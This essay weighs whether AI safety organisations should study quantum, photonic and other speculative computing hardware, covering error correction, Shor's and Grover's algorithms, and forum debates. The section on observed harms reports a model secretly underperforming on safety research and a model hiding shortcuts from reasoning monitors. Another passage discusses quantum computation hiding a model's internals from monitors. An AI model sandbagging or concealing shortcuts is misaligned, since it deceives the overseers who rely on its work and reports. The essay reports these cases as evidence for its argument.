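# Should AI safety organisations study speculative computing hardware?

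## Quantum computers, other unproven hardware, and the choice facing safety groups

AI safety organisations are research institutes, evaluators, government bodies, funders and laboratory teams that work to reduce risks from advanced AI. Nearly all the systems they study run on conventional digital chips. Some people argue that these organisations should also prepare for speculative compute paradigms, which are fundamentally different ways of computing that nobody has yet shown to outperform today's chips on useful work at scale. Quantum computing is the best-known example.

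An organisation that can pay for one more researcher-year could spend it on the risks of AI models already in use or on hardware that may never arrive. Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, concluded that expertise in quantum computing would probably not relieve the current bottlenecks in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, which favours spending the year on present risks. Schiffer (2022), in *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk*, called on scientists to start reducing the dangers of quantum computers before anyone has built a large one. A third option is to monitor the hardware with little effort and commit staff only after a trigger, an observable event that the organisation chose in advance.

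### What a researcher-year buys

Foresight effort is the staff time and money spent on developments that have not happened. It comes in four kinds, which require very different amounts of both. Scanning means reading the technical literature for signs of change, which takes a few days each quarter for one field. Forecasting means putting dates and probabilities on particular events, and a careful forecast that draws on outside experts takes weeks or months. Contingency planning means working out who would do what if the event happened. It can take most of a year because it needs people who understand both the hardware and the organisation's own work. Building defences means making the protections themselves and getting others to install them.

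Those durations are rough, but defences clearly take the most work of the four. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its project to replace vulnerable encryption in 2016 and released the first three finished standards in 2024, according to NIST's *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?*. The same page estimates that a newly standardised algorithm takes 10 to 20 years to spread through working systems. One researcher-year is therefore far more than scanning needs and enough for several forecasts or one decent plan, but it would contribute almost nothing to defences. The case for scanning should be judged separately from the case for building defences.

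### Why computing power matters, and what might supply it

Developers make AI models more capable partly by using more computation to train and run them. The price and supply of computation therefore affect how soon dangerous abilities appear and how many groups can produce them. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A much cheaper way of computing would ease this financial constraint. Sevilla and Moreno also worry that abundant computation could make practical some methods that are now too inefficient to use, and that the resulting systems might be more opaque or less safe. New hardware could also complicate compute governance, the oversight of AI through the chips and computing power it uses.

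The main candidates are these:

- Quantum computers store information in delicate physical states, such as those of single ions or superconducting circuits, and exploit the way those states interfere with one another.
- Photonic processors use light in place of electronic signals. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) credits them with higher speed and lower energy loss, but *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) places them at an earlier stage than their electronic analogue rivals and examines the power and chip area that go into converting signals between analogue and digital form.
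- Neuromorphic chips follow the example of the brain, as Jung, Kalcher and colleagues (2023), in *Neuromorphic Computing*, describe. Many designs use artificial neurons that exchange brief pulses.
- Analogue in-memory computing does arithmetic inside the memory that holds the numbers, which saves the energy of moving data back and forth. One possible component is the memristor, a device whose resistance depends on the charge that has already flowed through it.
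- Thermodynamic computers put random physical fluctuations to work, for example to draw samples from a probability distribution. Digital chips spend energy suppressing the same noise.
- Reversible computers avoid erasing information, because erasure dissipates energy as heat. Quantum computing is, in principle, a special case.

*AI4X Roadmap* (2025) judges in-memory and neuromorphic computing closer to realisation than other unconventional approaches, though both still need a large effort to reach industrial scale. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a survey of physical systems that perform neural computation, finds that none dominates. The technical literature does not yet give an organisation good reason to study only one candidate in depth.

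Claims of large speedups also need correcting because a new chip usually accelerates only part of a program. Aifer and colleagues, many of whom work at the chip company Normal Computing, apply this correction to their own proposals. If the accelerated part takes up a fraction *x* of the original running time, the whole program can run at most 1/(1 − *x*) times faster, a rule known as Amdahl's law. For example, if that part takes up 90% of the running time, the program can run at most ten times faster, however fast the chip is.

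### Qubits and error correction

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. Its quantum equivalent, the qubit, can be in a superposition of both, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the complex numbers α and β are called amplitudes (Klusch, Lässig and colleagues, *Quantum Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and it destroys the superposition. Quantum computers have a reputation for enormous power because describing *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, but measuring the qubits yields only *n* ordinary bits.

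A computer that merely held all the answers in superposition would return one of them at random, so the popular picture of a machine that tries every answer at once, which also appears in NIST's explainer, is misleading. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers reinforce each other. Researchers know how to do this for some problems but not for most.

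Physical qubits, the individual hardware units of a quantum computer, are also unreliable. *Maximum Likelihood Decoding of Quantum Error Correction Codes* (2026) puts typical error rates between 0.1% and 1% per operation or round of error checking. Useful algorithms need billions of operations. Even at a 0.1% error rate, a run of 1,000 operations has only a 37% chance of finishing without an error, and a run of 10,000 has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance.

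The remedy is to build one reliable unit, a logical qubit, out of many physical ones. Copying an unknown quantum state is impossible and looking at it does damage, so error correction works indirectly. The machine links the data qubits to auxiliary qubits and measures only the auxiliaries. The results reveal what kind of error occurred and where, without revealing the data, and an ordinary computer works out the repair. Extra qubits bring extra errors of their own, however. Adding them helps only if the physical error rate *p* lies below a threshold *p*ₜₕ. In the widely used family of topological codes, the logical error rate then falls roughly as

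(*p*/*p*ₜₕ)^((*d*+1)/2)

where *d*, the code distance, is the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the logical qubit undetected. Each increase of two in *d* divides the logical error rate by *p*ₜₕ/*p*.

Experiments have now passed the threshold. *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that Google used 101 physical qubits to hold one logical qubit at distance seven. The error rate was about 0.143% per correction cycle, and each step up in distance cut it by a factor of 2.14. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the company Quantinuum that used 73 physical qubits at the same distance. It measured about five errors per million rounds, and each step up in distance cut the error rate by a factor of about 12. The five-per-million figure rests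 on three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be half or double. Both error rates are for storing a logical qubit, which is easier than computing with one.

Codebreaking requires much more. Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026) estimate in *Scalable logical qubits* that it needs over 1,000 logical qubits with error rates of 10⁻¹⁵ or better. If each step up in code distance kept cutting errors by Quantinuum's factor of 12, reaching that rate would take about nine more steps and a little over 900 physical qubits per logical qubit. At Google's factor of 2.14, it would take about 37 steps. *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (2026) gives 1,000 to 10,000 physical qubits per logical qubit as a typical range for the surface code, the type of code Google used.

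Troyer and colleagues also warn that researchers use the term "logical qubit" for demonstrations of very different quality. One group ran circuits with up to 48 logical qubits on arrays of up to 280 atoms. Logical qubits made from so few atoms cannot come near the error rates that codebreaking requires, so a count of logical qubits means little without their error rate.

### Shor's algorithm and Grover's algorithm

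In *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, work that first appeared in 1994, Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently, in a number of steps that grows only as a polynomial in the number of digits. No published method for ordinary computers is nearly as efficient.

The method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, one can choose a number that shares no factor with it, such as 7, and divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is four. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49. Of its neighbours, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5. Some starting numbers fail, and another has to be tried. For a number hundreds of digits long, the period is far too long to find this way. A quantum computer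 prepares a superposition of many exponents, computes the remainders, and applies a quantum Fourier transform, which makes amplitudes cancel except near values that reveal the period.

This breaks RSA, one of the most common forms of public-key encryption. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can recover the primes can work out the private key. The best attack using ordinary computers takes about 2¹¹² operations on a 2,048-bit key, according to figures collected in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026). Elliptic-curve encryption relies on a different problem, the discrete logarithm. An observer sees a starting point on a curve and the point reached by adding it to itself a secret number of times, and has to recover that number. Shor's paper solves discrete logarithms by a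 related method that carries over to elliptic curves, so elliptic-curve encryption is vulnerable too. The attack on RSA would need just under a million physical qubits by a current estimate, and today's machines have at most a few thousand.

Grover's algorithm applies to many more problems but offers a much smaller speedup on each. *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (Grover, 1996) gives the example of a phone directory of *N* names in random order. An ordinary computer checks *N*/2 entries on average to find the right one, while Grover's method takes about √*N* steps. It starts by giving every entry the same small amplitude, 1/√*N*. Each round flips the sign of the right entry's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. This barely changes the wrong entries' amplitudes and raises the right entry's by about 2/√*N*.

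For a trillion entries, the quantum search takes about a million steps (the square root of a trillion), while the ordinary search takes about 500 billion. This is a quadratic speedup, and Grover's paper cites a proof that no quantum method can do substantially better when the data have no structure to exploit.

Two things reduce the practical value of this 500,000-fold gain. First, quantum steps are slow. The standard estimates allow a microsecond for one round of error correction, and an ordinary processor completes thousands of cycles in that time. Second, Grover's algorithm gains little from extra machines. If the trillion entries are split among a million ordinary computers, each has half a million checks to make, a millionth of the original work. A million quantum computers would each still need about 1,000 steps, so the advantage shrinks from 500,000 to 500. Large AI systems already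 run on many thousands of chips in parallel, and Grover's algorithm helps least in that setting.

The same weakness protects much of ordinary encryption. Żarski and colleagues note that a Grover attack on AES-128, a standard cipher for bulk data, would need about 2⁶⁴ evaluations, one after another. At one evaluation per microsecond, the attack would take nearly 600,000 years.

### Why quantum computing is the test case

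A cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) is one that can break widely used public-key encryption in a practical time. (A 2022 US memorandum uses "cryptanalytically relevant" instead, according to The Record's *White House wants nation to prepare for cryptography-breaking quantum computers*.) The defence is post-quantum cryptography (PQC), which consists of encryption and signature methods that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist quantum attack. Their security rests on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently with a quantum computer, though nobody has proved that it can't be done.

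Of the unproven kinds of hardware, quantum computing has by far the best record for checking the three positions. People have predicted when it would arrive for decades. Schiffer cites one extrapolation that gives even odds of 1,000 logical qubits in the 2040s, alongside company plans that aimed for about 2030. Annual surveys of experts track how opinion changes. Governments' preparations are also on record. An executive order in the Federal Register (2026) requires US agencies to move their most valuable and sensitive civilian systems to post-quantum cryptography (PQC) by the end of 2030 for establishing encryption keys and by the end of 2031 for digital signatures. Its stated reason is the threat from large-scale quantum computers, including the risk that adversaries collect data now and decrypt it once the machines exist.

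Quantum computing is an imperfect analogy for other hardware. Researchers have known since 1994 which systems a working quantum computer would break, and so what a defence would have to replace. A photonic or thermodynamic chip that made AI training cheap would have no such obvious target, and no standards body could draft a substitute for whatever it put at risk. The history of quantum computing is probably more useful for forecasting new hardware than for building defences against it.

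## The case for concentrating on present risks

The most detailed argument for leaving quantum computing to others comes from Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Moreno, who at first disagreed about it. Sevilla was a summer fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group on long-term risks, and Moreno took a doctorate in quantum computing in Madrid. In a 2019 paper, they examined whether current work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would still be useful if advanced AI ran partly on quantum computers. Sevilla also posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

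### Speedup, obfuscation and isolation

The paper reduces quantum computing to three rules of thumb for people who do not work on it:

- *Quantum speedup.* A quantum computer is a black box that performs certain computations faster, in the best cases exponentially faster.
- *Quantum obfuscation.* An observer cannot easily read what is inside the machine, because measurement destroys the superposition.
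- *Quantum isolation.* The speedup survives only while the machine stays cut off from its surroundings.

Most of the argument depends on the speedup. Sevilla and Moreno distinguish a compute overhang, a surplus of computing power that existing methods can suddenly use, from an algorithmic overhang, in which developers gain new kinds of method. They expect quantum computers to produce a compute overhang. Sevilla gives two reasons in *Quantum Computing*, a report he wrote for philanthropists later in 2019. Quantum algorithm researchers mostly look for faster versions of methods that ordinary computers already run. Quantum routines also work best as isolated subroutines, so a programmer could call one as a service and ignore what happens inside it. Alignment researchers could likewise assume that a very fast solver exists, design a safe system around it, and worry about the hardware later.

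This is probably right about algorithms, but the extra computing power could still matter. Sevilla himself notes that parallel chips arguably enabled deep learning in much the same way, and deep learning changed which systems safety researchers had to study. He also asks whether quantum computers could revive "dormant" methods that need too much computation today. One example is the Bayesian network, which represents a problem as linked probabilities and can require a lot of random sampling.

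The paper treats obfuscation as a more serious concern, because a tool that inspects an AI system's computation step by step would fail if the computation took place in a quantum state. It gives two reasons to think alignment research would survive this. First, most alignment researchers at the time worked on incentives, meaning how to get a system to report to its operators in a form they can understand, and few depended on reading the hardware. Second, oversight methods designed for ordinary machines might have direct quantum counterparts, so the work could still be useful.

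The point about what most researchers were doing describes the field in 2019. Interpretability researchers now study the internal activations of neural networks directly, and they could not read activations held in quantum superposition in the same way. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning would be less affected, because the machine has to output text as ordinary data. The claim about speedups does not depend on any research agenda, so it still applies in 2026.

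Sevilla and Moreno also named four possible exceptions: informed oversight, adversarial blinding, tripwires and side effects. Informed oversight means giving an overseer enough understanding to judge what an AI system has done, and adversarial blinding means keeping information from the system. An overseer with a quantum computer might have an advantage in both over a system without one, for instance by setting the system's rewards in a way the system could not decipher. If contact with the outside world spoils a quantum computation, the damage could act as a tripwire by revealing that a system had made contact without permission. Sevilla and Moreno had not studied this idea in depth and doubted that an efficient version exists. Side effects are the unintended changes that a system makes to its surroundings while it pursues a goal.

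Sevilla and his co-author called their work exploratory. They "weakly conclude" that knowledge of quantum computing is unlikely to help with the current bottlenecks in alignment, and Sevilla weakly advised against careers or funding at the intersection. In the comments under the summary, he said they would have pressed harder for quantum experts to safeguard current research if obfuscation had threatened its assumptions. The growth of interpretability is therefore a reason to revisit the obfuscation argument, but only if AI developers come to use quantum hardware.

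### Narrow speedups and a well-funded field

Evan Hockings, a doctoral student in quantum computing with an interest in existential risk from AI, wrote on the EA Forum, "I don't think quantum computing is going to be that useful that soon". He expected advanced AI and useful quantum computers to arrive at about the same time, so developers would have built the AI without quantum computers.

*Can Quantum Computation be used to mitigate existential risk?*, a 2023 fellowship project, proposed uses ranging from drug discovery to the delivery of medicines. Planning delivery routes is a form of the travelling salesman problem, and Hockings replied that quantum computers offer only a quadratic speedup on it. He added that shipping companies already know about quantum computing and don't need help from effective altruists.

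Moreno quantified the same doubts. He almost certainly wrote *Meditations on careers in AI Safety*, a 2022 forum post by a Spanish researcher in quantum algorithms who was finishing a doctorate and who cites the 2019 paper in his replies. He was 95% sure that advanced AI would not use quantum computing, mainly because error correction and other hardware requirements make quantum computers about ten billion times slower per step. With a quadratic speedup, such a machine would match a classical computer only on a search that takes the classical computer 10²⁰ steps, and running many machines in parallel raises that threshold.

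Moreno did expect quantum computers to be good at predicting how molecules and materials behave. Similarly, Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Quantum Technologies* (2026) reports clear progress towards codebreaking, materials design and chemistry, but lists machine learning among the "more speculative uses".

The other half of the case is that a safety organisation's money would add little to existing funding. Sevilla cites an estimate that about 7,000 people worked on quantum technology in 2015 with a combined budget of $1.5 billion. Google, IBM and Microsoft were already funding research on its uses in AI, so he thought an extra dollar would make little difference. He was also unsure that a philanthropist should want to speed up AI. Governments have since added a great deal of funding. The policy paper *Quantum technologies* puts the United Kingdom's commitment at £2.5 billion over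 a decade, or £250 million a year. A safety organisation that spent £100,000 on one researcher would add 0.04% to that annual figure.

The fellowship project had called the field neglected because the EA Forum carried 10 posts tagged quantum computing and 2,431 tagged AI safety. Hockings was right to reject those counts as evidence about the field, because they measure the attention of one community. Funding totals have a similar flaw, since they measure the effort that goes into building the machines and finding uses for them, and give very little information about how many people study how the machines would affect AI risk. Sevilla considered the hardware well funded but knew of nobody working on how it might affect AI strategy. The argument from funding is decisive against paying for quantum hardware or algorithms, but much weaker against paying for a short study of their consequences.

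### Observed harms, fast feedback and scarce people

The wider case for present risks applies to photonic or thermodynamic chips as much as to quantum computers. It starts from harms already observed. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

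OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and thought that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. If a safety organisation uses such models in its research, the quality of its work could fall without anyone noticing. Studying hypothetical hardware would take researchers' time away from looking for the cause.

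Work on existing models also gives quick feedback. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google could measure the damage, and it now uses the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A plan for an AI chip that might arrive in 2035 cannot be tested in a comparable way until about then.

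Moreno has also written about feedback, under the forum name PabloAMC. He reported that well-known researchers in another field stay out of AI safety because they find it hard to measure progress or develop intuitions about what works. He was describing AI safety as a whole, and he wanted the field to define concrete problems that would attract such people. The problem is worse for hardware that nobody can test. Quick feedback makes a researcher's time more productive, but it does not make a problem more important, and it can draw effort towards whatever is easiest to measure.

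Skilled people are also scarce. Moreno noted that AI safety is short of supervisors, and he expected to need a couple of years in the field before he could ask good questions. People who can judge how new hardware would affect AI must understand both hardware and AI, so they could probably do useful work on current models instead.

One commenter on *Meditations on careers in AI Safety* thought Moreno should spend a good deal of time working out how his knowledge of quantum computing might help, because the commenter had never met another effective altruist with a doctorate in the field. Moreno replied that one to three hours a month would probably be enough to follow the field, and that he could catch up quickly if something changed. That is at most 36 hours a year, or about 2% of a full-time job.

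Finally, work on distant technologies often becomes obsolete before anyone uses it. In 2018 Ewin Tang found an ordinary algorithm that removed the exponential advantage quantum computers were thought to have in recommending products to customers. Sevilla says that this and similar results dampened enthusiasm for quantum machine learning. Similarly, the 2023 fellowship project listed protein folding among the problems that ordinary computers could not handle, although DeepMind's AlphaFold was already predicting protein structures on ordinary chips. Anyone who had prepared for quantum computers to transform either task would have wasted at least part of the effort, and future AI models may be able to do such preparation with less effort. Two examples are too few to show how often this happens, though, and codebreaking is a clear exception because the threat has come from Shor's algorithm since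 1994.

### What the alignment argument leaves out

The best replies in these discussions accept the conclusion about alignment and ask about safety organisations' other work. Under the summary of the 2019 paper, the forum user Flodorner suggested that knowledge of quantum computing might help people forecast when advanced AI will arrive and which methods will dominate, which could then help them choose between alignment agendas. Sevilla agreed, but he saw little point in researching the subject further without some confidence that quantum computers would arrive before transformative AI and become a core part of it. That looks less likely now than in 2019, because AI has advanced much faster than quantum hardware.

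Mantas Mazeika, a machine-learning researcher who said he had no expertise in quantum computing, asked Moreno what a superintelligent AI could do once it had a quantum computer, whether or not quantum computing had helped to build it. Moreno's 95% figure does not cover this question. Moreno replied, with a smile, that such a system would be very capable at chemistry. That is a concern for anyone who tests AI models for help with chemical weapons.

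Sevilla's report for philanthropists covers security and governance in more depth than the alignment paper. He thought the search for quantum-resistant cryptographic standards had enough money and talent, and that getting people to adopt them in time was the bigger bottleneck. He expected a few large companies to run quantum computers as specialised equipment, because the machines need extreme physical conditions. That should make them relatively easy to track and regulate, but somebody would first have to forecast their development and work out which political levers exist. He recommended funding a 100-hour project on timelines and regulation, about a twentieth of a researcher-year.

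Elias Huber, a former quantum researcher, argued on the same forum in 2024 that quantum technologies deserve attention. He agreed that the need to act on cryptography was already clear, but he did not think funding the transition would be an effective use of philanthropic money. He saw working on it as a good career for people who already had the expertise.

The 2019 argument is therefore a good reason for an alignment team not to hire a quantum specialist. It is much less useful to a government body that has to keep records secret for decades, or to an organisation that oversees AI by tracking chips, and Sevilla and Moreno did not set out to answer either one's questions.

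## The case for studying new hardware early

Schiffer worries most about what quantum computers could do in chemistry. In his 2022 paper, he concludes that a machine with more than 1,000 logical qubits could raise existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential.

### Faster chemistry as an amplifier

Schiffer thinks somebody will very probably build a large quantum computer, because no known physical law rules one out and governments, companies and scientists all want one. He then looks for uses in which the machine would be an "enabler", meaning it would solve in reasonable time a problem nobody could solve before. An enabler's effects can arrive much more suddenly than those of a gradual improvement.

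Few quantum algorithms qualify. Shor's codebreaking algorithm does, but Schiffer doubts that codebreaking has much effect on existential risk, since other forms of encryption are available. He settles on digital quantum simulation, which uses a quantum computer to reproduce the behaviour of molecules and materials. Ordinary computers struggle with this because the quantities they must track grow exponentially with the size of the molecule. With a quantum computer, researchers could simulate many reactions instead of running slow, expensive experiments.

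From there he sees three routes to greater risk. The first is general and builds on the philosopher Toby Ord's view that human-made risks are already too high to sustain, so anything that speeds up technology without improving our control over it makes matters worse. The second is that simulation might replace some laboratory steps in gain-of-function research, which alters viruses to learn how they could become more contagious or lethal, so more people might attempt this research. The third is that a misaligned AI with cloud access to a quantum computer could do research that today requires people working in a laboratory.

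Schiffer says the uncertain timeline "is not crucial", because the routes to harm stay the same even if the machine arrives decades late. An early arrival, within 10 to 15 years, would only make the work more urgent. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a delay removes the danger, but it doesn't show that the work should start now. Whether the machine arrives in 2035 or 2080 matters a great deal to an organisation with one researcher-year available.

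The premise about simulation has also weakened since 2022. Schiffer's example of a task for quantum computers is simulating a key molecule in nitrogen fixation, the process by which living things turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the lowest energy of a standard model of that molecule on ordinary computers. The hard part was ranking many fairly simple electron arrangements, so they sampled 78,750 starting points and filtered them with increasingly accurate methods. Their error is about 1.25 kilocalories per mole, close to the accuracy chemists want, compared with about 63 in an earlier attempt.

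The result relies on extrapolation. Zhai and colleagues estimate that reaching the same accuracy directly would take about 23 hours on the Frontier supercomputer under ideal conditions, compared with 8.6 hours in a recent estimate for a quantum computer. A speedup of less than a factor of three would not make the quantum computer an enabler, because the calculation would be possible without it. Other molecules may still need a quantum computer, and finding the lowest energy is only the first step in understanding how the enzyme works.

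The pandemic route looks even weaker. When Mazeika asked about AlphaFold in the thread under *Meditations on careers in AI Safety*, Moreno replied that proteins are "quite classical", which is why AlphaFold works on ordinary chips. Sevilla has guessed, very tentatively, that quantum computing would not add much to biological risk, because no single bottleneck holds back biological design. Schiffer himself calls the scenario hypothetical and cites an analysis of why engineering a pandemic is harder than non-experts like him tend to suggest.

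Chemical weapons are a more plausible worry, but that risk already exists without quantum computers. *Quantum for Good and the Societal Impact of Quantum Computing* (2024) cites research showing that generative AI could design new chemical threats, and calls for controls on today's AI and supercomputers that could later extend to quantum machines.

Schiffer also acknowledges that quantum simulation could speed up vaccine development, let researchers study dangerous viruses without handling them, and help find catalysts that remove carbon dioxide from the air. He gives the risks more weight because humanity would get no second try after an existential catastrophe. But a vaccine that stopped such a catastrophe would prevent the same irreversible loss, so irreversibility is also a reason to value the benefits. It is still unclear whether quantum simulation would raise or lower existential risk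 overall.

### Well-funded machines, little-studied consequences

Huber's 2024 forum analysis covers quantum technologies in general, including sensors and communication. It uses three criteria that effective altruists often apply to compare causes: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how few people work on it) and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring). Huber gives his scores in words rather than numbers, and he attaches a large margin of error to those for importance and tractability.

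He rates importance high because quantum technologies could become part of basic information infrastructure. He sees risks from codebreaking, help with weapons of mass destruction, competition between great powers, and a split between China and the West into separate supply chains and technical approaches. The split worries him most because if one side made a breakthrough using an approach the other had not pursued, politicians might lack reliable assessments and not know whom to contact on the other side.

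Huber considers the consequences of quantum technology more neglected than the technology itself. By his count, governments had committed about $42 billion to the technology, so another donor would hardly matter. Far fewer people study what it might do, and Huber had met nobody else who worked on the China split except as a question of competition versus collaboration. He thinks it would be easy to draw more technically trained people into existing groups on responsible quantum development, but he is less sure what they could usefully do about the vaguer risks.

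The distinction is sound, but there is little evidence of neglect. Most of it comes from Huber's own experience and a cursory search of the forum, where Sevilla wrote four of the 13 posts tagged "quantum computing" and Huber wrote two.

Huber also thinks that some causes effective altruists already work on are probably more important. He leaves existential risks from AI that uses quantum machine learning off his list of important issues, because he saw significant obstacles to quantum computers improving AI much soon enough to matter. His analysis therefore supports some work on quantum governance but gives an AI safety organisation little reason to do that work itself.

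### Photonic and analogue chips

In the thread on Moreno's career, Mazeika wrote that he expected photonic and analogue hardware to have "enormous impacts on capabilities", similar in kind to those of graphics chips between 2012 and 2019, when deep learning took off. He saw quantum computing as another fundamental advance, a bit further off.

Photonic and analogue chips would help AI developers more directly than quantum computers, because they would speed up the arithmetic that neural networks already do. Developers could benefit without discovering a new kind of algorithm. However, Mazeika gave no figures, and Moreno said only that photonics had a chance of playing a role, as hardware was outside his expertise.

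Graphics chips also had a large head start, which the comparison leaves out. By 2012 manufacturers were already selling them in huge numbers to video game players, and programmers had tools for using them. Photonic chips have no such market, and converting signals still uses up energy and chip area. Photonic chips could have a similar effect on AI, but it would probably take longer to spread, which would give safety organisations more time to respond.

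### The lead-time argument

The arguments for studying quantum, photonic and analogue hardware follow the same general pattern. Institutions and standards take years to build, breakthroughs come without warning, rules are easier to shape early, and a few specialists cost little. An organisation that waits for proof will therefore start too late.

The claim about institutions has the best support. NIST needed eight years to produce its first post-quantum standards. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, so a replacement designed for quantum attacks was ready when a different threat appeared. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier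 schedule. Mosca's inequality can be used to set a deadline for starting such a migration, by comparing the time the migration takes plus the time data must stay secret with the time until a quantum computer can break the existing encryption.

Starting early can also lead to the wrong choice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) treats agility, the ability to replace one method with another, as a better measure of readiness than trust in any single algorithm. Early work on other hardware should likewise favour research that would still be useful if forecasts about that hardware turned out wrong.

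The evidence that breakthroughs come without notice is mixed. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, reported in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* (April 2026) that one group estimated it would take about 25,000 physical qubits to break a common form of elliptic-curve encryption, down from millions in the best estimates a year earlier. Google announced a more efficient attack the same week but withheld the details, publishing only a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the method exists without revealing it. Aaronson had warned in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* (December 2025) that researchers would at some point stop publishing such estimates, and perhaps already had.

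He has since moved towards openness. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* (2026), he leans towards disclosure, partly because a loud public warning would get people to migrate faster. He also guessed that the April results might bring the danger forward by only about a year, because somebody still has to build the machine.

Hardware develops more visibly than algorithms, which can improve in private and all at once. In a comment under his April post, Aaronson compared asking when a quantum computer will factor 35 to asking the Manhattan Project in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion. The better questions are about error rates and the number of physical qubits each logical qubit needs. Tracking error rates would give an observer a good deal of warning, while tracking only the size of the numbers factored would give almost none.

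A commenter on Huber's post with a doctorate in computational quantum chemistry similarly argued that useful quantum computers would start off bad and improve over time, so money for studying their risks could wait until they worked. Huber agreed that there would probably be a long warning, but noted that some designs, such as photonic ones, might scale up very differently from today's leading designs.

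His stronger reply was that by the time dangerous uses are close, profitable ones will be at least as close, so companies will have more reason to resist rules. Schiffer relies on a related problem, the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology to control it well, and later it has spread too far to control. The dilemma is as strong an argument against early rules as for them. If a regulator had decided in early 2025 to require licences only for quantum computers with more than a million physical qubits, that threshold would have been about 40 times too high by April 2026.

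Rules about who can use a computer should stay relevant longer than rules about its hardware. Huber doubts that a cloud provider could reliably detect a dangerous quantum program, and suggests verifying customers and limiting low-level access to the hardware. Providers of AI and supercomputing could start checking customers now and extend the checks to quantum computers later, much as *Quantum for Good and the Societal Impact of Quantum Computing* recommends. This is probably the most useful early work on preventing misuse, and it requires very little knowledge of quantum hardware.

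The cost of a few specialists depends on how much they have to cover. *What does it mean to become an expert in AI Hardware?* was written by a graduate student who spent about 100 hours on an initial look at the field. Lasting expertise takes more time. Having one specialist for each of the six kinds of hardware described earlier would require six people, a large share of the staff at many safety organisations. Quantum startups also pay well, as Moreno's job offer showed.

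### Does the argument prove too much?

The lead-time argument also applies to speculative technologies other than computing hardware. Institutions would need years to prepare for molecular assemblers or uploaded minds, and a few specialists in either would cost just as little. An organisation cannot prepare for everything it can imagine, and this argument does not help it choose.

Defenders of early study can reply that a technology deserves serious effort only if it passes two tests. Somebody must be able to state, step by step, how it would cause harm, and the defence must take longer to build than the likely warning time. The table applies both tests to the main cases.

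| Case | Known mechanism of harm | Defence with a long lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum codebreaking | Yes: Shor's algorithm recovers private keys | Yes: a new algorithm takes 10 to 20 years to spread |
| Quantum simulation of weapons | Partly: nobody has shown that simulation is the bottleneck | Partly: customer checks can begin on existing machines |
| Photonic or analogue AI chips | Partly: cheaper computation speeds up AI in general | Unclear: there is no agreed defence to build |
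| Quantum machine learning | Weak: Aaronson expects only modest benefits, and not soon | Unclear |

Thermodynamic and reversible computers would fare about as well as photonic chips, and uploaded minds would fail because they lack a stated mechanism. Only codebreaking clearly passes both tests, and governments already pay for defences against it. The filter therefore leaves most AI safety organisations with short studies of the two partial cases, such as how much simulation would help a weapons programme, or who would gain if AI computation became ten times cheaper.

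The filter can also exclude threats that turn out to be real. Before 2026, nobody could have described step by step how an AI model would find the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported, so that threat would have failed the first test. The defence existed anyway because quantum codebreaking had passed that test. When two defences cost about the same, an organisation should prefer the one that would also work against threats it has not thought of.

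## The case for cheap monitoring, and the arithmetic of waiting

Most unproven hardware is too poorly understood to defend against yet, but not safe to dismiss. The middle position is to monitor it lightly, decide in advance which events would justify preparing, and prepare only when one of them happens.

No safety organisation appears to have published a full version of this position for computing hardware, though parts of it exist. Moreno's one to three hours a month covers monitoring but sets no triggers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) comes closest. It recommends that regulators review their thresholds and lists of controlled technologies at least once a year. It cites a possible model, the US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which must by law review its list at least every two years.

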